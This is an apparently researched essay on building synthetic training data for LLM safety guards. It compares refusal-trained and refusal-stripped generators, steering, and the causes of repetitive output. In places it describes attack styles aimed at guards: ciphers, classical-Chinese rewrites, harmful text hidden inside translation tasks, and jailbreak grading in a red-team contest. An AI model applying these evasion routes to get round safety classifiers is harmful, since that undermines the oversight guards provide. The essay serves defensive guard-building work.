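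A generator that complies fully can still lose the harm in a text. The uncensored models in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* did so in 16 of the 200 forum posts they rewrote. The other rewrites were good substitutes for the original posts, with no significant differences in the researchers' tests. That is encouraging for uncensored generators, although these models had real posts to rewrite and didn't have to invent examples.

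### Six generators for one guard

Lee and colleagues compared six generators by training the same small guard on requests from each in turn and averaging the guard's AUPRC over four tests.

| Source of added requests | Type of generator | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.812 |
| Random word swaps and similar edits | – | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Refusal-trained | 0.819 |
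| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-trained, probably with few refusals | 0.821 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | Refusal-stripped | 0.821 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | Refusal-trained | 0.822 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Refusal-trained | 0.836 |

Every generator helped, but those that don't refuse showed no clear advantage. The best was Gemma, a refusal-trained model, and the worst was the base model, which did slightly worse than random word edits. The four in the middle are too close to rank, because repeated runs with the same generator typically varied by 0.003 to 0.006. On F1, the stripped Llama 2 scored higher than Gemma, 0.739 to 0.736, but that difference is also within the variation between runs.

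Lee and colleagues wrote the start of every model's reply, the technique that had made Gemma comply, so their refusal-trained models mostly complied. Comparing these with unrestricted models therefore doesn't show that refusals are harmless. The results suggest that a maker who can control how the reply begins would gain little by switching to an unrestricted generator. They are weaker evidence about hosted models that don't allow this.

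The two versions of Llama 3.1 make the fairest comparison because they are the same size. The guard's average score was 0.007 lower with the base model's data, entirely because of ToxicChat. On that test, the guard scored 0.659 with the base model's data, 0.714 with the refusal-trained version's data, and 0.684 with no synthetic data. On OpenAI's moderation test, it scored higher with the base model's data, 0.874 compared with 0.855. But both versions received the same prompt, a chat with an instruction to follow, which suits a chat model. The base model might have done better with a document to continue.

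The models in the other comparisons differ in several ways. Gemma was the smallest of the six, and each family was trained on different text. The table includes Llama 2 only with its refusals removed, so it can't show how removing them affected the data.

The design may also have hidden some of the benefit of an unrestricted generator. Llama Guard 3 labelled the examples in every run, so attacks disguised well enough to be labelled safe would have made the guard trained on them worse. The comparison covered only requests, because a stripped Llama 2 wrote the harmful replies for every generator. All the generators were judged on the same four public tests, which mostly contain familiar kinds of harm, so a generator that covered rare categories or unusual attack styles would have gained little credit for it.

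### Steering towards a concept

Deshpande and colleagues asked whether steering produces better training data than prompting does. They studied hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness (answers that a supplied document doesn't support). For each, they replaced the faulty examples in an existing dataset with generated ones, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on real examples. They measured AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random faulty example above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

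| Concept | Original examples | Prompted | Best steered | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four concepts, but the last column shows that most steered runs did not. Those 112 runs, which added the vector at every layer of the model, produced 29 wins. Another 24 runs on unfaithfulness, which added the vector at a single layer, produced 12, for a total of 41 wins in 136. Comparing the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run also favors steering, although Deshpande and colleagues had refined each prompt over four to six rounds. The difference on hallucination, 0.002, is too small to mean much.

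Steering never performed best on toxicity, the concept closest to a guard's work. Strengthening the steering vector made the text only slightly more toxic. The prompt, which told the model that its text would help improve detection systems, worked better. The three concepts on which steering performed best are faults that a chat model can produce in response to requests it wouldn't refuse. The study is therefore good evidence about steering, but weak evidence that getting around refusals improves a guard's training data.

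Stronger steering often made the data worse. When one method was used for hallucination, the classifier scored 0.988 at the weakest setting compared and 0.645 at the strongest. As the vector grew, the replies contained more hallucination, but they also became shorter and less coherent, with a poorer vocabulary. In seven of the study's eight combinations of model and concept, sets of replies became more repetitive as steering increased. Deshpande and colleagues measured this by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. Individual replies lost less variety than the sets did, so someone who read only a few might not have noticed the repetition.

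To find a good setting without training a classifier each time, they recommend scoring a small sample for success (how strongly the replies show the fault), coherence and diversity. After rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, the operator takes the harmonic mean,

H = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity),

and picks the setting with the highest H. Unlike an ordinary average, a harmonic mean drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25, while three scores of 0.6 give 0.6 either way. The heuristic therefore prefers a setting that is decent on all three counts to one that produces vivid but repetitive examples.

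The harmonic mean, H, predicts the classifier's performance only modestly. In the runs that steered every layer, its correlation with AUROC ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, depending on the concept and the measure of diversity. In the single-layer runs it was about 0.6, but these covered only unfaithfulness. Coherence alone was a better predictor on three concepts, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.88, but on sycophancy its correlation was −0.69, so anyone who relied on it there would have chosen badly. H was a weaker predictor on those three concepts, but its correlation was positive on all four. Success alone had a negative correlation on every concept, so the examples that showed the fault most strongly tended to make worse training data.

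A larger generator didn't help either. The 7-billion-parameter model balanced success, coherence and diversity significantly better than the 32-billion-parameter model in 8 of 16 comparisons, and worse in 2. Both models are from the OLMo 2 family, so this may not hold for other families, but Lee and colleagues also got their best result from their smallest generator.

Deshpande and colleagues replaced the original examples because when generated examples are added to them instead, the classifiers all score similarly, and even poor steered data seems to do no harm. A guard maker who already has plenty of real examples may therefore see little difference between generators. The choice matters more for a harm category or attack style with no real examples, but then the maker also has no real examples to test the guard on.

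## Why generators repeat the same few ideas

A generator that never refuses can still write the same attack thousands of times, because g(s), the chance that it attempts style s in a given sample, can be tiny for all but a few styles. A larger dataset doesn't help much.

### How often a rare style turns up

If samples are independent and each has a chance g of using a certain style, n samples contain n·g examples of it on average. The chance that they contain none at all is

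(1 − g)^n ≈ e^(−n·g).

| Chance per sample | Expected in 100,000 samples | Chance of none | Samples needed to expect 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | almost 0 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 50 million |

If the style makes up 1 in 50,000 samples, the guard's training set of 100,000 will probably include it, but there is a 41% chance that the set contains it no more than once. At 1 in a million, even 1.26 million samples, the size of Astroware's whole corpus, would have a 28% chance of missing it. If attackers use a hundred styles that rare, a set of 100,000 will miss about ninety of them.

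### Sampling favours likely text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied these probabilities in 14 models. A few tokens usually hold most of the probability, and the rest is spread over a long tail that mixes sensible continuations with nonsense. The probability is concentrated even when the task calls for an even spread. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile.

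The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities. This makes rare sensible tokens more likely, but also nonsense tokens, and there are many more of those. Excluding the least likely tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because any cut-off drops some sensible tokens or lets in some nonsense. To measure how much variety is lost, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a judge model to identify tokens that could lead to a valid text, then sampled only from those for the first two steps. The resulting texts scored 0.40 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The scores varied a lot between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

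Small losses of diversity at each step multiply over a whole text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid texts that a model writes, divided by the number that exist. They consider a text with m points at which more than one continuation would be valid, and assume that the probabilities fall geometrically from each token to the next. They prove that if the model almost never writes an invalid text, its diversity is at most about 2^(−m), or about a thousandth when there are ten such points. The proof assumes an idealized task with texts of fixed length, but in exact calculations on strings of random digits, the trade-off between validity and diversity was also worse for longer strings.

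A dataset maker can tolerate more nonsense than a chatbot's operator can, since nobody has to read the failures. The dataset maker could reasonably sample at a high temperature and filter the results, but a filter for nonsense may also remove encoded attacks, which look like nonsense to many models.

### Training rewards typical answers

Chat models usually go through two kinds of training that can narrow their output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people preferred when comparing answers.

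People seem to prefer answers that sound familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias. They measured it on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where both answers in a pair addressed the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The weight of this effect, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

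If several answers are equally good, their model of preference training predicts that

new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β,

and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a base model puts a harmful request as a plain question 999 times in 1,000 and as a cipher once. With γ = 2, the odds against the cipher go from 999 to 1 to about a million to 1. A set of 100,000 samples that would have had about 100 ciphers will now probably have none. (The value of γ here is invented. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't simply go into it.)

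Typicality bias is probably not the main cause, though. The same paper scores the variety of poems written by one family of models at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after preference training 10.8%, so about 70% of the drop came before preference training began.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*) found that when output diversity collapses depends on the training data. They tested three lines of Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

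| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line learned to imitate the output of just two other models and lost most of its variety in that stage. The Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources and lost less in the same stage, even though it started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all of its variety. None of these stages depends on whether the model learns to refuse, so a helpful-only model trained on the answers of one or two others could be as repetitive as any refusal-trained model.

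Reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs less varied even without biased raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the usual goal of maximizing average reward. If one answer earns slightly more than the rest, a model maximizes its average reward by always giving that answer. But this loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than their target data, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to that data whether they start with too little variety or too much.

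### One prompt, similar samples

Dataset makers often send the same prompt template thousands of times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repeated prompting by asking each of 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts that mean nearly the same thing have a similarity near 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so adding more generators may add less variety than expected.

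Models do repeat ideas, but the raw similarity scores overstate how much, because answers to the same request are similar even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used Jiang and colleagues' data to compare answers that shared a prompt but expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, in a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

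Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Of these responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The models also made 36 other comparisons, most of them very rarely. They produced 26 of the 37 comparisons only in responses that offered several metaphors, never as a single answer.

This suggests asking for several examples at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a handful of responses and the probability of each. For poems written after preference training, the method raised variety from 10.8% to about 30%. The researchers also had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions by various methods, then fine-tuned three small models on the results. The small models averaged 32.8% on mathematics tests before this training and 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time. The average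 was 34.3% after training on questions requested in lists of five, and 36.1% with lists that included probabilities.

Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on questions with a known set of correct answers. When GPT-4o was asked to list as many answers as possible, its first 100 covered 92.8% of the set, compared with 77.6% under the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. But nobody has a complete list of attack styles, so makers of training examples can't check their coverage this way.

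It is also unclear how much of the repetition is a fault. Schaeffer and colleagues note that "time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison. The same doubt applies to attacks. If most attackers type the blunt question that the generator produces most often, repetition does little harm to the guard's performance on their requests. The harm arises when attackers usually ask something different, including when they deliberately look for something unusual.

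### Repetitive insults in a rewriting task

The most direct evidence about repetition in harmful text comes from Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*. They used five refusal-stripped models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito families to write toxic versions of harmless sentences. They took neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with clean human rewrites, and negative but non-toxic reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Every model got the same prompt, with a few examples and an instruction to add profanity if possible while preserving the meaning.

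They then trained a small model on each synthetic set to do the reverse, turning toxic text into neutral text, and tested it on human-written toxic sentences. The joint score measures whether the output is non-toxic, keeps the original meaning, and is fluent.

| Source sentences | Generator | Distinct insults in training set | Meaning kept | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Humans | 390 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
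| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.620 | 0.434 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 72B | 293 | 0.634 | 0.451 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.645 | 0.428 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.623 | 0.455 |
| ParaDetox | Cogito 8B | 310 | 0.619 | 0.459 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.481 | 0.322 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 72B | 326 | 0.559 | 0.362 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.544 | 0.349 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.490 | 0.338 |
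| SST-2 | Cogito 8B | 371 | 0.472 | 0.334 |

When GPT-4.1 judged a further comparison, the model trained on human data won between 51% and 62% of the contests that weren't ties. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a narrow vocabulary of insults. Qwen3 32B, for example, overused one swear word.

Their own numbers support this explanation only weakly. The SST-2 set from Qwen3 32B had 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, but scored just 0.338. On average, the SST-2 sets had more distinct insults than the synthetic ParaDetox sets (360 compared with 326) but scored much lower. Within each source, a larger vocabulary didn't go with a higher score either. The correlation is about −0.05 for the ParaDetox sets and −0.5 for the SST-2 sets, though with five points each, these figures show little more than that there is no clear positive trend.

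Loss of meaning explains the SST-2 results better. Those models kept much less of the original meaning, and their output was less fluent. Pletenev and colleagues say that adding toxicity to an already negative sentence often distorts it. A model trained on such pairs learns to change the content along with the tone.

The smaller gap for the ParaDetox sets, between 0.022 and 0.053, remains to be explained. Here the models kept about as much meaning as the one trained on human data, but they left more toxicity in the text. A narrow vocabulary could cause this, since a model may not learn to remove words it rarely saw in training. The dominance of one word, which a count of distinct insults might miss, doesn't clearly explain the results either. Among the five most common terms in each set, the top word made up 42% of uses in the human data, 41% in the Llama 3 8B data and 56% in the Qwen3 32B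 data. Llama 3 8B's balance was closer to the human data, yet Qwen3 32B's data scored higher with both kinds of source sentence.

The study can't show whether removing refusals caused the repetition, because it didn't include the unmodified models. It also used only one prompt template, with an explicit instruction to use profanity. The task was detoxification, which requires a model to replace an insult and keep the rest of the sentence, while a guard model only has to classify the sentence as harmful. A guard model may already detect an insult because of its earlier training, even if that insult never appears in the synthetic examples.

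### Human and synthetic answers to the same questions

Ordinary text shows a similar difference in vocabulary. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compares human answers to about 13,500 questions and instructions with answers from 12 models. The human answers scored 89.15 out of 100 for variety of wording, and the models' answers scored 79.60. For variety of meaning, the scores were 0.9713 and 0.9507 on a scale from 0 to 1.

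The gap in wording is partly due to length. According to an appendix, these scores measure variety within single answers, and a longer answer has more room for repetition. The synthetic answers averaged 243 tokens, compared with 79 for the others. The scores for meaning compare sentences from answers to many different questions, so they were bound to be high for every set of answers. They don't show how varied a model's answers would be if it answered one question a thousand times, which is closer to how a guard maker uses a generator.

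Vocabulary growth gives a comparison that depends less on the length of each answer. By Heaps' law, a text of n tokens contains about

V(n) = K · n^β

different words. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for preference training.) The fitted β was 0.618 for the human answers and between 0.53 and 0.58 for the models. With the fitted values of K, a million tokens of human answers would contain about 64,000 different words, and a million tokens from GPT-4o about 46,000. The gap widens with more text, since ten times as many tokens multiply the human vocabulary by 4.1 and GPT-4o's by 3.6.

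Schaffelder and Gatt also tested whether several generators are better than one. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of answers and measured its perplexity on human text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 8.3 before fine-tuning, 11.0 after training on answers from Llama alone, 6.9 with answers from four models, and 4.3 with human answers. Mixing generators brought the data closer to human writing, despite the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues found, but human answers still worked better. The four models also differed in style and training, so the improvement may not be due to the number of sources.

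### Words, topics and attack ideas

A training set can be diverse in its words, its topics or its attack ideas, meaning the attack styles it uses. A thousand blunt questions, each about a different crime, have plenty of words and topics but only one attack idea, while a thousand requests about shoplifting could use dozens of attack ideas.

Variety of wording is the easiest kind to measure, but it can be quite misleading. In stories written by Karouzos and colleagues' models, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A guard maker who chose a generator by counting distinct phrases would have picked the Think model, even though its stories were more alike in meaning.

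Embeddings come closer to measuring topics, but they can also overstate the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompt in five ways. The most effective version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of how widely the responses spread out, averaged over 12 topics, rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas only rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. A growing share of the responses also contained no idea that the labelling model could classify.

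Attack ideas are harder still to measure, because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. It may place a plain question about fraud closer to a role-play about fraud than to a plain question about arson. This may be why the many new clusters in the *HarmAug* data didn't help its guard with encoded attacks. Counting attack ideas means labelling each example by style, which only works for styles the labeller has thought of. Estimating how many styles never appeared requires a different method.

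## What the generator does not know or may not be used to write

Asking for an attack style by name works only if the generator knows what the name means. If a slang term spread after the generator's training ended, taking more samples or removing refusals will not help. The generator may know enough to write other material, such as text about the sexual abuse of children, but the law or the maker's caution rules out using it for this.

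### Words and schemes newer than the model

A model can sometimes infer the meaning of an unfamiliar slang term from the rest of the sentence. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented slang in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same ambiguous words innocently, then replaced each of those words with a Pokémon name. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.981 precision and 0.587 recall, so almost everything they flagged was about opioids, but they missed about 33 of the 80 opioid tweets on average. The models had already learned these names as Pokémon, which may have caused errors, although real slang often reuses familiar words too ("blues" can mean oxycodone).

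A generator has a harder task because it has to supply the word itself. It can write a convincing message from a drug dealer, but only with terms that were in use when its developer collected the training data.

The gap does little harm if the guard learns to recognize a drug offer from the text around the drug's name. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) presents a detector that works roughly this way and handles unseen drug terms and euphemisms better than earlier methods. A guard trained on old slang might also do this to some extent, though one with under a billion parameters will probably infer less from context than GPT-5 does. Coded hate speech is likely to be harder to detect, since a post may contain little besides the code word. Most of the models used to write the *PersonaHate* data date from 2024, so that training set is very unlikely to include a code that spread in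 2026.

Guards also receive requests about whole subjects missing from their training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a 1.7-billion-parameter guard. Over two months in 2026, the company had to deal with 15 new threats. Some were new ways of disguising a request, and others were subjects the guard had not been trained to block, including misinformation about territorial sovereignty and help with gambling. Sangfor mostly learns of such subjects from its customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through.

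The three models that wrote the missing gambling examples (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) already had plenty of knowledge about gambling. The examples had been missing because nobody had asked for them. Sangfor's staff now give the generator a description of the subject and at least 30 examples to imitate, and get back about 4,000 samples, half of them harmless. The same method should help when the generator lacks the knowledge, because 30 messages that use a new term show a model how to use it. But somebody has to find those messages first, and the generator learns only what they contain. If a new scam has three common scripts and all 30 messages follow one of them, the other two will probably stay missing.

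Sangfor's system also searches for subjects that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation to an embedding and measures the average distance to the ten nearest training examples. If that distance is larger than for 99% of the training examples, the system keeps the conversation and groups it with similar ones. Staff review any group of at least 30 conversations. This should work well for a new subject discussed in plain terms, but it seems less suited to coded language, since a drug offer made of everyday words may lie close to harmless training text.

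### Languages and dialects

There seem to be few direct measurements of how well generators write harmful text in less common languages. In Astroware's preliminary tests, a guard trained only on English missed many more of the translated prompts. This shows that a missing language matters, but not how good the text added to fill the gap has to be.

A generator whose training data in a language is mostly news and official documents will probably write threats and scams in the same style. Real users write in dialect, spell by ear and mix in words from other languages. Translating English examples has the same limit, since the translating model can only write the version of the language it was trained on. The labelling model may have learned no more of the language than the generator, in which case it won't detect how the examples differ from what real users write.

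A better prompt would not fix a gap in what the generator knows. One of the attacks on Sangfor's guard rewrote requests in classical Chinese. Ming and colleagues had a model derive rewriting rules from examples, covering archaic words, particles and sentence structure, and apply them to ordinary requests in ten harm categories. The method worked because the model could already write classical Chinese, and it would have produced only a caricature of a dialect the model barely knew.

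### Technical knowledge that developers remove

Some knowledge is missing because developers took it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They had a model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on such topics. Their stricter filter then removed any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier late in training to keep documents that contained the terms but were harmless.

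The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the removed subjects when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated knowledge. They then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

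A guard maker therefore can't expect stripping a model's refusals to restore what a filter removed. Lee and colleagues' stripped Llama 2 needed only 100 examples to become compliant, but 100 examples can't replace 8% of a model's training data. A stripped version of a filtered model would agree to help and then make up the details. A helpful-only model or a base model trained on the same filtered data would lack the same knowledge.

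O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others about filtering for harmful content. None of the statements gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed or how well the filter worked. A maker who uses one of these companies' models as a generator therefore can't look up what is missing.

The experiment used small models, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they scored 50% on a public four-choice biology test. A much larger model might reconstruct more from the text that remains after filtering. The filtered models could also use facts given in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, when they could read the abstract. A maker can therefore still get accurate examples from a filtered generator by putting the right documents in the prompt, but must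 obtain, store and protect those documents.

### What a guard learns from false technical text

A generator that lacks a fact tends to write a fluent procedure with some wrong steps rather than leave a gap. This can happen even without a filter, especially when the procedure depends on hands-on experience that people seldom write down. Its frequency is hard to measure because experts would have to check hazardous answers against correct ones.

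A false procedure still has the technical vocabulary and evident purpose of a true one, whereas pseudo-compliance leaves out the harmful content. A false procedure is therefore good enough for training a guard meant to block all instructions for making a nerve agent, whether or not they are correct.

A failed experiment in *Deep Ignorance* gives some indirect support. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to make them false, subtly in one version and drastically in another. They hoped that training on the false text would further suppress the models' knowledge, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biological concepts and so better at exploiting cues in the tests. (Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the original version of the main test.) False text apparently keeps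 many of the associations of true text. That is encouraging if a guard only has to recognize the subject, but it also suggests that such text is poor material for training a guard to tell a working procedure from a useless one.

False text does more damage when the real procedure uses different words. A generator might always describe a method that needs specialist equipment, for example, when the method that works uses ordinary products. If v is the share of real harmful replies that resemble the generator's version, the guard's recall is

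recall = v · (recall on familiar replies) + (1 − v) · (recall on unfamiliar replies).

If the two recalls were, for illustration, 0.95 and 0.40, total recall would be about 0.90 when v is 0.9 but about 0.68 when v is 0.5. The maker can't estimate v without knowing the real procedure.

This problem mostly doesn't affect input guards. The exception is when an expert asks about a single step in technical terms without mentioning the goal, because a generator that has no knowledge that the step exists can't write that question.

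### The same blind spot in an evaluation

If the same model helps write the training data and grade the test, the test may miss what the data lacks. The grading method in *Constitutional Classifiers* shows how this could happen. To measure how much harmful information a jailbreak had extracted, Anthropic's team collected five answers to each question from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer, sorted by topic, then merged the five lists into a rubric of phrases that several answers shared.

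Typical helpful-only answers covered about two thirds of the topics in the rubric. In the team's automated tests, a reply had to cover at least a quarter as many topics as a typical helpful-only answer, with a minimum of two. In the contest for outside attackers, it had to cover half as many as the helpful-only answer. For example, if a rubric had 12 topics and a typical helpful-only answer covered eight, a reply would need to cover two in the automated tests and four in the contest.

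A fact that the helpful-only model never mentioned can't be in the rubric, so a reply that revealed it would get no credit for it. If the model made the same mistake in several answers, the mistake could enter the rubric, and a reply that repeated it would get credit. Both points are inferences from the method, not measured results.

The effect on the published results was probably small. The protected model in the contest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an appendix mentions a helpful-only version of that model as a source of reference answers. The two versions presumably had much the same knowledge, so a jailbreak could extract little that was missing from the rubric. The gap would be larger if a developer reused the rubrics for a model with more knowledge, or if attackers could bring in outside documents.

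The team also used reference answers from a helpful-only model to filter the training data. They kept an automatically generated attack only if the reply it produced overlapped enough with a helpful-only answer to the original question, because attacks that drew irrelevant replies had made the classifiers worse. For the automated tests, they dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful reply from a helpful-only model. This would exclude a request in a cipher that the helpful-only model couldn't read, even though a more capable model might decode it and answer.

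### Material that developers may not or will not generate

Guards often have to cover subjects where generating examples is illegal or dangerous. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the list of harms for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard for images and text. The list includes child sexual exploitation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including AI-generated ones, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law on text is less straightforward. An existing offence covers possession of any item, such as a document, that contains advice about abusing children sexually, and a file of harmful replies for training an output guard could plausibly fall under it. Requests that contain no advice carry less risk, so examples for an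 input guard are probably easier to supply.

These laws also made it hard to test AI models. In November 2025, the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that the law either barred companies from checking whether a model could produce such material or put them at serious legal risk if they tried. Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) set out a broader version of a planned defence for authorized testers, which would also cover advice on grooming. According to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

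The provision is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, but only lets the government create the defence through regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the minister's assurance that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that testing would be subject to strict safeguards. The government does not appear to have made any regulations yet.

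Even with regulations, the defence may not help guard makers much. It covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. An authorized tester could presumably check whether a model produces abuse material. Keeping the results to train a guard is a different activity, which the Act doesn't mention. A lawyer might argue that it is connected with testing, but a cautious company would want written confirmation.

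Guard makers seem to publish little about how they train for child sexual abuse without examples. Several partial substitutes exist:

- The maker can describe the harm in the written policy of a guard like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.
- Templates can produce requests without a generator. Górski and colleagues did this for self-harm, though the results are bound to be repetitive.
- Harmless examples on the same subject are legal and teach the guard what to let through. Anthropic's team generated conversations about whether international law bans chemical weapons, for instance, and how civilians can protect themselves.
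- For images, software can compare files with a database of known abuse material. The British database holds millions of files, but this kind of scan can't find a new image.

Researchers can also leave out child abuse. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* omitted it to avoid creating material that others could misuse, so the study's results on outside guards don't extend to that subject.

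For weapons, the main obstacle is that the text itself is dangerous. Anthropic's team had a helpful-only model write harmful replies about chemical weapons, so a company with good security can generate at least some of this material. But the team gave outside attackers only questions with non-hazardous answers, so the contest left out the most dangerous details. A smaller maker has reason to be more cautious, because a file of accurate weapons instructions would be a target for theft. It may be better off with a generator that gets the details wrong, if the false text is close enough to accurate instructions in vocabulary and purpose.

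### What the protected model cannot produce

One could argue that many of these gaps don't matter, because a guard protects a particular model. If that model can't produce instructions for making a certain pathogen more dangerous, its output guard will never have to recognize them. This argument is strongest when the generator is a helpful-only version of the protected model. The two share their pretraining, so the protected model probably can't write from memory anything that the generator can't.

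But users can supply the harmful text themselves and ask the protected model to do an innocent-sounding task with it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* tested nine models on nine such tasks with 1,357 harmful texts. When the task was translation, the models produced a harmful reply 51% of the time on average. Across the nine tasks, Qwen3 gave a harmful reply to a given text in about four, while Llama 3 did so in fewer than 0.2. Outside guards were also unreliable. The detection rates of four guards fell by at least 0.25 when the researchers mixed the harmful text into longer harmless passages.

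An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote all of those texts, so the larger models probably already knew most of the content. The study therefore shows that models will process harmful text that users supply, but it doesn't show that they can use facts they never learned. *Deep Ignorance* provides evidence that they can, because its filtered models answered biology questions well once they had the abstract.

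A search tool can provide the text without the user's help. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, because a person could use the same tool. That seems right for a single fact that is easy to find, but it is less convincing when the model has to find a dozen sources, translate some of them and combine them, and the guard has not been trained on any example of the result.

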